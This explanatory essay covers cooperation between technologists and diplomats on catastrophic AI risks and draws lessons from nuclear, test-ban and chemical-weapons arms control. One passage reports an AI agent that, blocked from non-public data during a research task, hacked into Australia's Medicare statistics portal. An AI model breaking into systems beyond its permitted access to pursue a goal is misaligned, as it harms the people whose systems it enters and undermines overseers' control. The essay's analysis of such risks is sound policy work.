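# How technologists and diplomats work together on catastrophic AI risks

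## Who has to work together, and on which risks

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence (AI) causes severe, irreversible or globally disruptive harm. The harm could come from people who misuse an AI system, from a system that escapes human control, or from armed forces whose use of AI escalates a confrontation towards war. Technologists, the people who build, test or study AI systems, know most about what these systems can do, but only governments can make commitments that bind states. Technologists and diplomats have therefore begun to work together through scientific reports, unofficial meetings, government talks, warning lines, company disclosures, joint tests and research on how to verify compliance with agreements. They focus mainly on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

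The wording "severe, irreversible or globally disruptive" follows *Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks*, a research project by Ebner, Jamal and colleagues at the Graduate Institute in Geneva. It sets no threshold for severity, but lawmakers need one. *California SB 53 September 2025* (State of California, 2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of a few listed things, such as giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. Fifty deaths or serious injuries is a low threshold for calling a risk "catastrophic". The law also excludes lawful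 activity of the federal government, which covers most of what the US military might do with AI.

### Misuse, loss of control and military escalation

In 2025 several AI companies released new models with extra safeguards after tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science that more than 100 experts helped to produce. These test results are not evidence that anyone has built a weapon. The evidence is firmer for cyberattacks, where the companies' own security analyses indicate that state-associated groups already use AI tools in their operations. Either kind of misuse can involve a developer in one country, a user in another and victims in several more. Stricter rules in the developer's country may not be enough, because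 firms can move to avoid them.

The case of lost control happened in Australia on 19 June 2026, when an AI agent (a system that carries out a task over many steps by itself) broke into a data portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, was running the agent internally without the usual safeguards of a public model. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. The agent's task was to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, it hacked into the Medicare statistics portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

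The incident is worth studying, though it was not a catastrophe, because an ordinary research task ended with an intrusion into a foreign government's computers, and staff at a company across the Pacific noticed it. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed an Australian government address for public tip-offs, where staff found the message about a day and a half later. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, then described it in a speech at the United Nations and told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed by the slow disclosure, as Hollingworth (2026) reported in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), where it called the breach "a new kind of cyber incident"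 and offered to help work out how developers and governments should handle the next one.

Military escalation came closer to mass harm. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), a CNN story based on four unnamed sources, describes an incident in the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran. The US military circulated an intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Just before the operation, with military aircraft in the air and armed personnel preparing to board, officials looked harder at the report and found that an analyst had produced it with a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo.

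Boarding the ship would not necessarily have led to war, but it would have put American forces on a Chinese vessel because of a machine's mistake, and Beijing would have had to guess why. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, argue that current systems could already speed up an escalation and flood leaders with information in a nuclear crisis. Human control is only a partial answer. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, discusses the episode alongside a 2024 joint statement in which the United States and China agreed that AI should have no authority to launch nuclear weapons. Both countries could have kept that promise and the ship incident would still have happened, because humans were giving the orders, with a false report in front of them.

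Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, complained that the technology world was too busy with imaginary doomsdays to attend to this one. The complaint has some merit. The risk chapters of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but none deals specifically with military use, and California's definition mostly excludes it. Yet when Ebner and colleagues asked 17 experts to rank seven AI risks, military use was clearly ranked the most severe, though the sample is tiny. Who can act on each risk may explain the mismatch. A company can test a model for knowledge of pathogens, but it has much less say over what a navy does with a chatbot's answer at short notice. The burden of dealing with military use therefore falls on governments and their diplomats.

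Some harms from AI don't need an international response. Bengio and colleagues list the drawbacks of coordinating across borders, including lost sovereignty, less room for regulators to experiment, and long negotiations between countries that want different things. The case for coordinating despite these drawbacks is strongest where a country can't protect itself alone.

### What each group holds and lacks

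Governments ran the programmes that built the first nuclear weapons, so their officials controlled the technology from the start. But private companies build the leading AI systems, so a state that wants to limit those systems must first find out from the companies what the systems can do.

Developers hold the models and test results, and are often the first to know that something has gone wrong. In the Medicare case, OpenAI had documented the breach about four weeks before the Australian government learned of it, and may have known earlier. Developers can also refuse a customer. Early in 2026 Anthropic, another leading American developer, kept its safeguards against fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance in a standoff with the US Department of War. Ebner and colleagues see this as a responsible act but also a failure of governance, since the protection depended on one private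 firm's judgement. A rival could decide differently. Companies cannot make commitments on behalf of their own or any other government, and widespread distrust of them limits how much weight others give to what they say.

Diplomats can turn a shared worry into a commitment between states, which developers cannot do, but they rarely know the systems well. Experts in the Geneva survey named lack of technical knowledge among the main barriers that keep governments from acting on AI risks in advance. In the same survey, only diplomats gave confidence in governance as a reason for worrying less. They may know the institutions better than the other respondents do, or they may know the technology less well, but 17 answers are too few to tell.

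One remedy is to train officials. The Institute for Security and Technology, the American non-profit that published Kelly, Mishra and Murphy's *Before the first AI crisis* (2026), runs a programme that gives mid-career national security staff hands-on training in technical literacy. Another is to change whom the companies send. Ebner and colleagues recommend members of model development teams over corporate policy staff.

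Regulators can require developers to report risks. California requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to its Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, and to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers must also send the office summaries of any catastrophic risk they find in their internal use of models, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. Other jurisdictions have similar rules. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion article that the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP) republished from Forbes, puts New York's reporting window at about 72 hours and describes rapid-reporting rules in China. The US federal government has so far favored a voluntary approach. An executive order of June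 2026 directed agencies to design a voluntary scheme under which developers would give the government up to 30 days' access to certain models before release.

These powers do not extend abroad. Once a report reaches California's officials, the law lets them pass it to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but it does not list foreign governments. The law also counts loss of control as a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, so the Medicare breach would probably not have triggered a report even in OpenAI's home state. Australia would have had no right to see a report if there had been one.

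Regulators in most countries, as in Australia, deal largely with AI systems built outside their jurisdiction. In 2024, developers in the United States produced 64.5% of the world's notable models and developers in China produced 24.2%, according to figures that Bengio and colleagues reproduce.

The other groups find researchers the easiest to believe. On a scale of one to five for qualities such as trustworthiness and willingness to share safety information, the Geneva respondents gave the academic and research community 3.67 and companies 2.54. Researchers can also work across political lines. More than 30 countries and international organisations, including China, nominated members of the panel that advised on the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. But researchers have no authority over anyone. That report makes no policy recommendations, and outside experts who try to test a company's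 models often have limited access to them.

Some organizations belong to more than one of these groups. An AI safety or security institute is a government body that tests advanced models and studies their risks, so its staff are both technologists and public employees. They may find it easier to explain a test result to a minister than a company's employees would, because they have no product to sell.

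### Official and unofficial talks

Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. Track 1 talks are official talks between governments. Track 2 talks are among non-officials, such as scientists, company staff and former officials. Track 1.5 talks are also unofficial, but some serving officials take part. The AI dialogue that Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026 is an example of Track 1 (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The American statement calls the subject "super intelligence", the Trump administration's new name for AI, while the Chinese statement keeps "AI" (ChinaTechNews.com, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

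Nothing said in the unofficial tracks commits a government, so participants can try out ideas that a foreign ministry would have to reject as formal proposals. But for the same reason, any agreement they reach binds nobody. Its value depends on whether someone takes it to a meeting where governments make decisions.

The *International AI Safety Report* began partly in this way, according to *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy* (Cuéllar, 2023). Staff at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, argued for an international panel of experts who would validate technical knowledge and build scientific consensus. This work among non-officials resembled Track 2. The staff also worked behind the scenes with the British government as it prepared the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, which resembled Track 1.5. At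 the summit, governments backed a scientific report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which gave the idea official standing.

Cuéllar was Carnegie's president when he wrote this, so he was crediting his own institution. The stages also didn't fit their labels exactly. The summit's closing session was not strictly Track 1, because company chiefs and civil society groups, including Carnegie, sat alongside heads of government.

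### Facts, trust, commitments and checks

On any diplomatic track, people who meet about AI risk may be trying to do one or more of four jobs, and it is easy to mistake progress on one for progress on another.

Agreeing on facts means settling what AI systems can do and which dangers are real. The GCSP article claims that the major powers have made considerable progress on this and are converging on four extreme risks: cyber escalation, help with biological or chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and autonomous systems that their operators cannot predict or control. The last is the most disputed. The article acknowledges that even full agreement would leave each country free to do nothing.

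Building trust means giving each side reason to be less suspicious of the other, usually through confidence-building measures, which are modest steps such as notifications or visits that do not limit anyone's capabilities. Getting to know each other also helps. Many of the digital ministers, diplomats and company leaders at Bletchley were meeting for the first time, and Cuéllar thought the relationships they formed were arguably as important as the commitments they announced.

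A commitment is a promise about conduct, such as the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. Verification means checking whether the other party is keeping that promise. A joint statement does not let the United States and China inspect each other's launch systems. Within one country, a regulator can demand documents and seek penalties, but states have to negotiate how they will check on each other. Leaders in the closed session at Bletchley were already asking how they could "trust but verify".

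The jobs also differ in difficulty. Ebner and colleagues conclude that cooperation is most feasible in the near future on training and capacity-building, incident reporting and a shared vocabulary of risk, because none of these requires anyone to reveal sensitive technical details or give access to computing power. All three mainly help with facts and trust. Commitments that include checks require much more and are likely to be rarer. Most channels do more than one job, so the table lists each channel's main job and one other it can help with.

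| Channel | Main job | Also helps with |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific assessments | Agreeing on facts | Building trust |
| AI summits and United Nations forums | Making commitments | Agreeing on facts |
| Unofficial dialogues (Tracks 1.5 and 2) | Building trust | Agreeing on facts |
| Government talks (Track 1) | Making commitments | Building trust |
| Incident channels between governments | Building trust | Agreeing on facts in a crisis |
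| Company disclosures | Agreeing on facts | Checking companies' own promises |
| Joint testing of models | Agreeing on facts | Checking |
| Verification research | Checking | Making commitments |

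## The nuclear precedent: physicists in arms control

Proposals for controlling catastrophic AI risks often borrow from nuclear arms control, where physicists and diplomats have worked together since the 1940s. The collaboration began badly. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr warned Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt of a coming arms race, and suggested telling the Soviet Union about the atomic bomb project. Churchill thought Bohr was "very near the edge of mortal crimes" (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021, *International Control of Powerful Technology*). Yet within two years the US government had asked a group that included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer to design a system of international control. That plan failed, but some later efforts by scientists fed into treaties. Their success often depended less on better physics than on having prepared something useful before governments wanted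 it.

### The Acheson-Lilienthal report and the Baruch Plan

In January 1946 Dean Acheson, a senior official in the US State Department, took charge of a committee on controlling atomic energy. The committee recruited a board of five consultants, led by David Lilienthal, the head of a government-owned power company. Another member was J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the Los Alamos bomb laboratory. The other three were executives of a telephone company, a chemical company and General Electric. Oppenheimer taught his colleagues the physics and drafted much of their report.

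In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) unanimously rejected the obvious solution of banning atomic weapons and sending inspectors to check. Generating atomic power and building a bomb require largely the same steps, so inspectors would have to search for illegal intentions inside legal factories. A single uranium enrichment plant might need 300 inspectors. Good scientists would not want to spend their careers policing factories, and inspectors would also fall behind the science, because they could not look for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of.

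The consultants based their solution on the fact that uranium was indispensable for making bombs, so whoever controlled all the uranium could control bomb-making. They proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the mines and run every dangerous stage of production. Countries could still do research and operate power stations under licence. Inspection would become much simpler, because any national enrichment plant would be a violation, whatever its stated purpose. The Authority would also spread its plants around the world, so that no country would gain a decisive lead if the system collapsed and governments seized the plants on their soil.

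Part of the scheme relied on Oppenheimer's belief that engineers could "denature" reactor fuel by mixing in another isotope, making it useless for weapons and safe to hand out. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that this was not technically possible. The other consultants knew little about atomic energy and could hardly have caught the error.

Acheson's committee also estimated that the information the United States would have to disclose just to discuss the plan might save a well-equipped country one of the five years it would otherwise need to build a bomb. AI developers face a similar calculation when they explain a dangerous capability to a foreign government.

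President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the American proposal at the United Nations. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for somebody else's report, and he changed its terms before presenting the plan in June 1946. Under his version, violators were sure to be punished, and the permanent members of the Security Council could not use their veto to escape punishment. The Soviet Union would have to submit to a survey of its uranium resources at the start, before the United States gave up anything of comparable value. Private industry would keep a larger role in mining. Lilienthal's consultants declined to work under Baruch, partly so they could criticise him freely. John Hancock, a banker on Baruch's team, complained that scientists were "unbending" and carried this habit into international politics.

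Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, first banning the bomb and destroying existing weapons within three months, then working out the controls. In December the UN's atomic energy commission endorsed the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote achieved nothing because the Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council.

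Wu (1972), in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for the US Congress, argued that the plan failed because it did not combine effectiveness with acceptability. The scientists worked out what an effective system would require and left it to others to ask whether Moscow would accept it. The diplomats then treated the technical requirements as if they would settle the political argument. American officials also thought they had time. They estimated that the Soviet Union would need 5 to 25 years to build a bomb, but it tested one in August 1949.

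Better teamwork might not have saved the Baruch Plan. Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said decades later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. But scientific advice may have had a small effect even in Moscow. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes an October 1946 letter in which Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation, warned that the Soviet position was weak because it seemed to oppose all verification. Within weeks Stalin publicly endorsed "strict international control", and his diplomats added inspection to their proposals. Skobeltsyn's advice probably improved the Soviet case without changing Soviet aims.

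### Pugwash and the ABM Treaty

In 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell and a group of scientists including Albert Einstein issued a manifesto calling on scientists to meet and assess the danger of nuclear weapons. Two years later 22 people from both sides of the Cold War gathered in Pugwash, a Canadian fishing village that gave its name to the conferences that followed. In what diplomats would now call Track 2 talks, participants came as individuals and spoke off the record, though many had good contacts in their governments.

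Rethinking Security's *Pugwash dialogue across divides* (2025) repeats the common view that Pugwash laid the foundations for the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972. Slides on the website of ICTP, a physics institute in Trieste, quote a 1972 memorandum to the leadership of the Soviet Academy of Sciences that supports this view. The memorandum traces these three treaties and three other agreements to Pugwash proposals. But it comes from the papers of Mikhail Millionshchikov, who led the Soviet Pugwash group and had good reason to tell his superiors that Pugwash was worthwhile.

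Scientists' record on the test ban is mixed. In 1962 American and Soviet scientists at a Pugwash conference suggested placing sealed, automatic seismometers on each other's territory to detect underground explosions. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took up the idea in a letter to President Kennedy that December. But the 1963 treaty did not cover underground tests, so it needed no seismometers. Public pressure probably mattered more than the scientists' proposal. *The Role of Scientists in Reducing Nuclear Threats* (von Hippel, 2025) argues that politicians are more likely to listen to scientists when the public is engaged. Radioactive fallout from atmospheric tests, above all from a huge American explosion at Bikini Atoll in 1954, had engaged the public.

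The case that scientists influenced the ABM Treaty is stronger, because the treaty rested on an idea that many people found absurd, that defences against missiles could be dangerous. Anti-ballistic missiles shoot down incoming missiles. If one side can stop most of an attack, the other will build more missiles to get through. In a crisis, the defended side might also be tempted to strike first, hoping its defences could stop whatever missiles the enemy had left. American scientists made these arguments to Soviet colleagues at Pugwash and similar meetings in the 1960s, when Soviet leaders still thought it strange to object to defence. In 1972 both countries agreed to strict limits on anti-ballistic missiles.

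Rani's *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, which draws heavily on the work of the political scientist Matthew Evangelista, found good reason to think that the Pugwash meetings changed some Soviet scientists' minds, but only weak evidence that those scientists then changed their government's policy. Soviet leaders had other reasons to want limits on missile defence, and Rani thought it about as likely as not that they would have agreed to them without being persuaded that missile defence was destabilising. Because the study chose a famous success, it is a poor guide to what an ordinary dialogue achieves. It is better evidence of how much dialogue can achieve when scientists have access to decision-makers who are already looking for a deal.

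Historians may never settle how much Pugwash influenced arms control. According to an EA Forum wiki page, a commissioned literature review found relatively strong evidence that Pugwash played an important role in both the 1963 and 1972 treaties. That review, *Pugwash literature review* (Rubinson, 2019), also lists obstacles to studying Pugwash, including the privacy of the conferences. The privacy let participants speak freely, but it also makes their influence hard to prove.

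The political scientist Emanuel Adler gave a broader explanation in 1992. He used the term "epistemic community" for a network of experts who share beliefs about how something works and what governments should do about it. In his account, American physicists and strategists around 1960 developed the idea that two enemies could have a common interest in a stable nuclear balance. Some of them joined or advised the Kennedy administration. The idea then spread to the Soviet Union, partly through Pugwash. By the time formal talks began in 1969, negotiators on both sides shared some concepts.

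Adler's account explains why two governments that distrusted each other could discuss missile defence in similar terms. It is less convincing as proof that they believed what they were saying. According to more recent scholarship mentioned by a specialist who commented on Rani's study, many American policymakers never accepted nuclear parity and kept looking for an advantage. An expert community can supply the language of an agreement without changing what the signatories want. Officials could likewise learn to talk about "loss of control" of AI while their ministries keep racing to develop it.

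### The 1958 Conference of Experts

In 1958 the American and Soviet governments were considering a ban on nuclear tests. They tried to settle the technical questions first, asking scientists whether a monitoring network could detect violations. Experts from four Western and four communist countries met in Geneva that July and August. James Fisk, a physicist from Bell Laboratories, led the Western side, and the geophysicist Yevgeny Fedorov led the Eastern side. The Americans saw the meeting as technical. The Soviet delegation included an experienced diplomat, Semyon Tsarapkin, which suggests that Moscow recognized the meeting was also political.

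After seven weeks they agreed on a design. About 170 stations on land and ten ships would detect sound waves, tremors and radio signals, and collect radioactive debris. Underground tests were the hardest problem, because from far away a buried explosion can look like an earthquake. The experts thought the network could usually distinguish the two down to about five kilotons, a third the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Inspectors would visit the site of any event that remained suspicious. The report was unanimous, and the day after the conference closed, President Eisenhower offered to negotiate a treaty.

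The design depended on very little data, most of it from a single underground test in Nevada in 1957. In October 1958 the United States carried out several more, and the new recordings showed weaker signals than the experts had assumed. Their main method for recognising an earthquake also proved less reliable. By American estimates, the network would achieve the promised performance only at 20 kilotons, rather than at five. To perform as promised, it would need more stations, better instruments or more inspections. When the American delegation presented these findings in January 1959, the Soviet side refused to reopen a report that both sides had accepted.

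The next problem was that explosions could be muffled. A bomb buried in solid rock crushes the rock around it and sends out strong waves. In a large enough cavity, the pressure on the walls is much lower, so the rock flexes instead of breaking and the waves are weaker. Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, calculated that this could reduce the signal by a factor of about 300. *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026) calls such claims exaggerated. But a 1966 American test in a Mississippi salt cavity showed that the effect was real, producing a signal about 70 times weaker than normal. The explosion was tiny, though, and digging a cavity for a large one would be an enormous and conspicuous job.

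A second group of experts met in Geneva at the end of 1959 and could not agree even on the science. By then, scientists on each side were defending their government's position. The political dispute narrowed to how many inspections to allow each year, and by early 1963 the Soviet Union was offering up to three while the United States wanted seven. The disagreement reflected Washington's fear of secret tests and Moscow's fear that inspectors would be spies. The 1963 treaty banned tests everywhere except underground, and the question of underground tests stayed open for another three decades.

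The experts of 1958 were competent, but they, or the governments that sent them, failed to agree on a way to revise the findings when new evidence arrived, so each correction looked like a trick. An agreement that relied on today's tests of AI models would run into this problem much sooner, because a new model or a new way of using an old one can make a test obsolete within months.

### Twenty years of rehearsal

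In 1976, the multilateral disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts, which Sweden had proposed. Governments appointed its members, most of them seismologists. Their task was limited to working out how countries could exchange and process earthquake data from around the world. They were not asked to decide whether a test ban was a good idea or whether any country was cheating.

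The group kept meeting for twenty years, including long periods when no government was seriously negotiating a ban. It also tested its ideas in three trials. In 1984, participating countries sent one another basic measurements, such as when a wave arrived and how strong it was, over weather services' telecommunications network. In 1991, they exchanged full recordings of the ground's movement, which contain much more information. In the third trial, which began in 1995, they sent data to a prototype international centre near Washington. Each trial revealed practical problems, such as incompatible formats and slow connections, that the group would have missed if it had only designed the system on paper.

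When negotiations for a comprehensive ban began in 1994, diplomats therefore had people with long experience of running a network. The treaty they concluded in 1996 provides for 321 monitoring stations, 170 of them seismic. The group's narrow task had helped it survive the worst years of the late Cold War, because a seismologist could improve a data format without conceding anything about inspections.

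The end of the Cold War, rather than good preparation, created much of the political will for the treaty. The treaty has still not entered into force, because nine countries whose ratification it requires, including the United States, have not ratified it. It has nevertheless had an effect. According to von Hippel and colleagues, every nuclear-armed country except North Korea has complied with it since 1998. The Trump administration has accused Russia and China of small secret tests, but it has offered no evidence in Russia's case and only ambiguous seismic evidence in China's.

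### Seismometers in Kazakhstan and the weapons laboratories

In 1985 the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, stopped Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration was not interested. A group of scientists decided, without waiting for negotiators, to show that such a halt could be verified.

At a workshop in Moscow in May 1986, Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, proposed that the NRDC and the Soviet Academy of Sciences jointly run seismic stations around each country's test site. His host, Evgeny Velikhov, a physicist and close adviser to Gorbachev, spent the weekend seeking government approval and then signed. On 9 July, American seismologists arrived in Kazakhstan with their equipment and began to set up three stations around the main Soviet test site, where American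 diplomats had been unable to place instruments.

The stations also addressed the question of whether seismometers could detect small nuclear tests. Seismologists usually studied earthquakes at low frequencies, but small explosions stand out better at higher ones. On a Norwegian recording from 1979, waves from a distant earthquake dominate the low frequencies, while a half-kiloton Soviet test shows up clearly in a higher band. The team in Kazakhstan put its seismometers in boreholes 100 metres deep to escape surface noise, and later set off chemical explosions to measure how well the local rock carried seismic waves. This work made it harder to argue that small tests would go undetected.

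The project took years to affect American policy. The House of Representatives voted in August 1986 for a moratorium on all but the smallest tests, provided that the Soviet Union reciprocated. The Senate did not have enough votes to stop testing until 1992, when a new law also required the government to start negotiating a full ban. Von Hippel and colleagues took part in much of this and naturally emphasize their own work, but their practical lesson, that demonstrations and visits attract more attention from politicians than papers do, is plausible. In 1989 the same network persuaded the Soviet navy to lend it a missile cruiser for a day, and a helicopter with a neutron detector sensed a nuclear warhead on board from 70 metres away. American negotiators had been insisting that nobody could tell nuclear cruise missiles from conventional ones without intrusive inspection.

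The project depended heavily on Velikhov's access to Gorbachev. It also required both countries to reveal little secret information, since a seismometer outside a test site records ground motion, which shows almost nothing about how a bomb works.

Scientists from the weapons laboratories were harder to bring together. In 1988 the two governments let teams measure an explosion at each other's test sites, and some bomb designers from the two sides met for the first time. The NRDC, the Federation of American Scientists and a young official in the Soviet foreign ministry then organised workshops with laboratory scientists from 1990 to 1993. At one of them, in October 1991, the American physicist Thomas Neff suggested to Viktor Mikhailov, a Soviet deputy minister, that uranium from old warheads could become fuel for power stations. Under the resulting deal, Russia diluted 500 tons of weapons-grade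 uranium from about 20,000 warheads. Over two decades the diluted uranium supplied roughly half the fuel for American nuclear reactors and earned Russia about $17 billion.

After the Soviet Union collapsed, American and Russian weapons scientists began to work together officially. The directors of the two countries' main weapons laboratories exchanged visits in early 1992, and from 1994 a formal programme paired their staff to protect nuclear material in Russia. American specialists helped install radiation detectors at gates and stronger locks, and helped set up computerised records of how much material each site held. Both sides feared theft, and Russian institutes badly needed the money. The scientists also respected one another as people who had solved the same problems in secret. The two sides kept quarrelling over access to the most sensitive buildings, and Russia ended most of the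 cooperation in 2014 as relations broke down over Ukraine.

It was easier to agree on selling uranium and improving locks than on helping with the inner workings of a weapon. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews a 2024 study by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, which found that sharing complex nuclear safety technologies required close technical contact and a lot of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. American and Chinese AI companies might share a list of dangerous incidents fairly easily, but sharing a safety method would be much harder if they could only explain it by showing how a model was trained.

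### How the International Atomic Energy Agency checks

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) dates from 1957 and grew out of President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme (Nuclear Policy 101, *Lecture 5 Part 1*, 2021). Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and to accept safeguards, which are the agency's checks on their nuclear material.

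A country first declares what nuclear material it has and where. Each plant must then account for its material, much as a bank accounts for cash:

**material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − measured closing stock**

If a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 20 and ships out 30, it should have 90 left. If it finds only 88, two kilograms are missing. In a large plant, small differences may be measurement error. The International Atomic Energy Agency worries most about losses approaching a "significant quantity", which for plutonium is eight kilograms, roughly the amount that might be enough to make a bomb. Inspectors visit to check the plant's records against the material itself. They count and weigh containers, take samples, and install cameras and tamper-evident seals.

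Even perfect accounting records can show only that declared nuclear material is where it should be. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme, partly at undeclared sites. In 1997 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) introduced the Additional Protocol, which countries may choose to sign. It requires broader declarations and gives inspectors access to more places. The five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty do not have to accept full safeguards. If the IAEA finds a violation, it can report it to the UN Security Council, where the response depends on politics.

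The US Department of Energy notes the irony that the IAEA relies on inspection methods that the Acheson-Lilienthal report had judged inadequate. The IAEA can rely on them because it attempts less than the report's consultants did in 1946, when they wanted to keep every country, including the two strongest, from having a bomb. It mainly tries to detect diversion of nuclear material early enough for others to react, and most of the countries it inspects don't want a bomb.

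### Is AI enough like nuclear technology?

In 2023 Sam Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI proposed an international body like the IAEA for the most powerful AI systems. Versions of this "IAEA for AI" would set safety standards, do technical research, help countries use AI safely or inspect developers. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found the IAEA among the most popular models, though most of those that discuss it also stress its limits.

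The most serious difficulty is deciding what an inspector would count. Plutonium can only be in one place, so a theft leaves less of it in the inventory. The weights of an AI model, the numbers that make up a trained system, are a file that a thief can copy, and the IAEA's accounting equation would show nothing missing. Advanced chips are a better equivalent of uranium, because they are physical objects and few firms can make them. Several works in Hatz's review therefore propose controlling chips. But chips don't emit radiation that inspectors could detect, and controlling them does little once somebody has released a model's weights. How far inspectors could check chips or models is now its own research field.

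*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) compares nuclear inspections with tests of AI models. Under a 1987 treaty, inspectors used neutron detectors to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. American and Soviet experts could agree on what the reading meant. AI researchers have no comparable instrument to show whether a model will behave dangerously, and they often disagree about the results of the tests they do have.

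Ownership is another difference. Oppenheimer was advising the government that owned the bomb, while private companies own the leading AI systems. Industrial firms did build and run wartime bomb plants, and three of Lilienthal's four colleagues were corporate executives. But those firms were contractors with no bomb to sell, and they were not competing to release a better one. A modern board of consultants would need outside specialists who could challenge the companies' technical claims. Without them, it might accept another mistaken claim like "denaturing" because only the companies' experts understood it.

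The speed of AI development may be the hardest difference to manage. The Group of Scientific Experts had twenty years to refine its network, while the physics of earthquakes stayed the same. Fujimoto and Benz warn that AI may have changed by the time negotiators finish. Hatz adds that the most relevant nuclear comparison may change faster than scholars can study it. Many early works compared AI with the 1940s, when the bomb was new, while more recent ones use the Non-Proliferation Treaty and later arms control as the comparison.

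After Hiroshima, nobody doubted that an atomic bomb could destroy a city, either. Experts still disagree about how likely the worst AI risks are, and governments have had no comparable shock. Zaidi and Dafoe, who list many of these differences, caution that the attempt to control the bomb in the 1940s is only one case, and that a single large event could have changed its outcome.

People who defend the comparison usually accept these differences. Fujimoto and Benz keep it because nuclear arms control dealt with risks of a similar scale and left the longest record of hostile superpowers building ways to check on each other. AI researchers also already know the basic ideas, which saves time. Hatz goes further, arguing that a comparison can be useful because it fails. A designer who finds out exactly why IAEA accounting would fail for software learns what a substitute must do. Nuclear theory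 also supplies concepts for describing rivalry, and the history makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. The United States seriously offered to hand its bomb factories to an international authority in 1946, so an international body for AI is at least conceivable.

The last of these arguments is the weakest, because Baruch's version of that offer helped to damage the negotiations. Hatz's other two hold up better. Although the nuclear record is a poor model for an AI agency, it does offer good advice on procedure, such as agreeing in advance how to revise technical findings, rehearsing before there is a treaty, and asking early what the other side could accept. It also gives some indication of when such work succeeds. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose study Hatz reviews, argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both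 wanted to stop the bomb from spreading. They see no similar basis for a broad AI agreement until the major powers agree on what stability in AI would mean.

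## The biological and chemical precedents: scientists and industry at the table

Nuclear inspectors visit a fairly small number of closely guarded plants, many of which belong to governments. Inspectors looking for chemical or biological weapons would have to enter ordinary businesses with trade secrets, so the treaties on these weapons are in some ways a closer precedent for AI. The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997. Its inspectors, who work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, routinely visit private chemical plants. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors, and in 2022 its permanent staff was a support unit of three people (Revill, Borrie and Lennane, *Back to the Future for Verification in the Biological Disarmament Regime*, 2022).

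### How the chemical industry came to accept inspectors

In 1978 the American delegation to the chemical weapons talks in Geneva invited the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main US trade group, to advise it. This arrangement lasted several years, and associations in Australia, western Europe and Japan advised their own delegations. Tucker (1998), in *Strengthening the BWC*, credits this contact with building trust on both sides. The American association helped shape the rules on inspections and confidentiality. It then gave the treaty its "unqualified support", which was crucial to winning US Senate approval.

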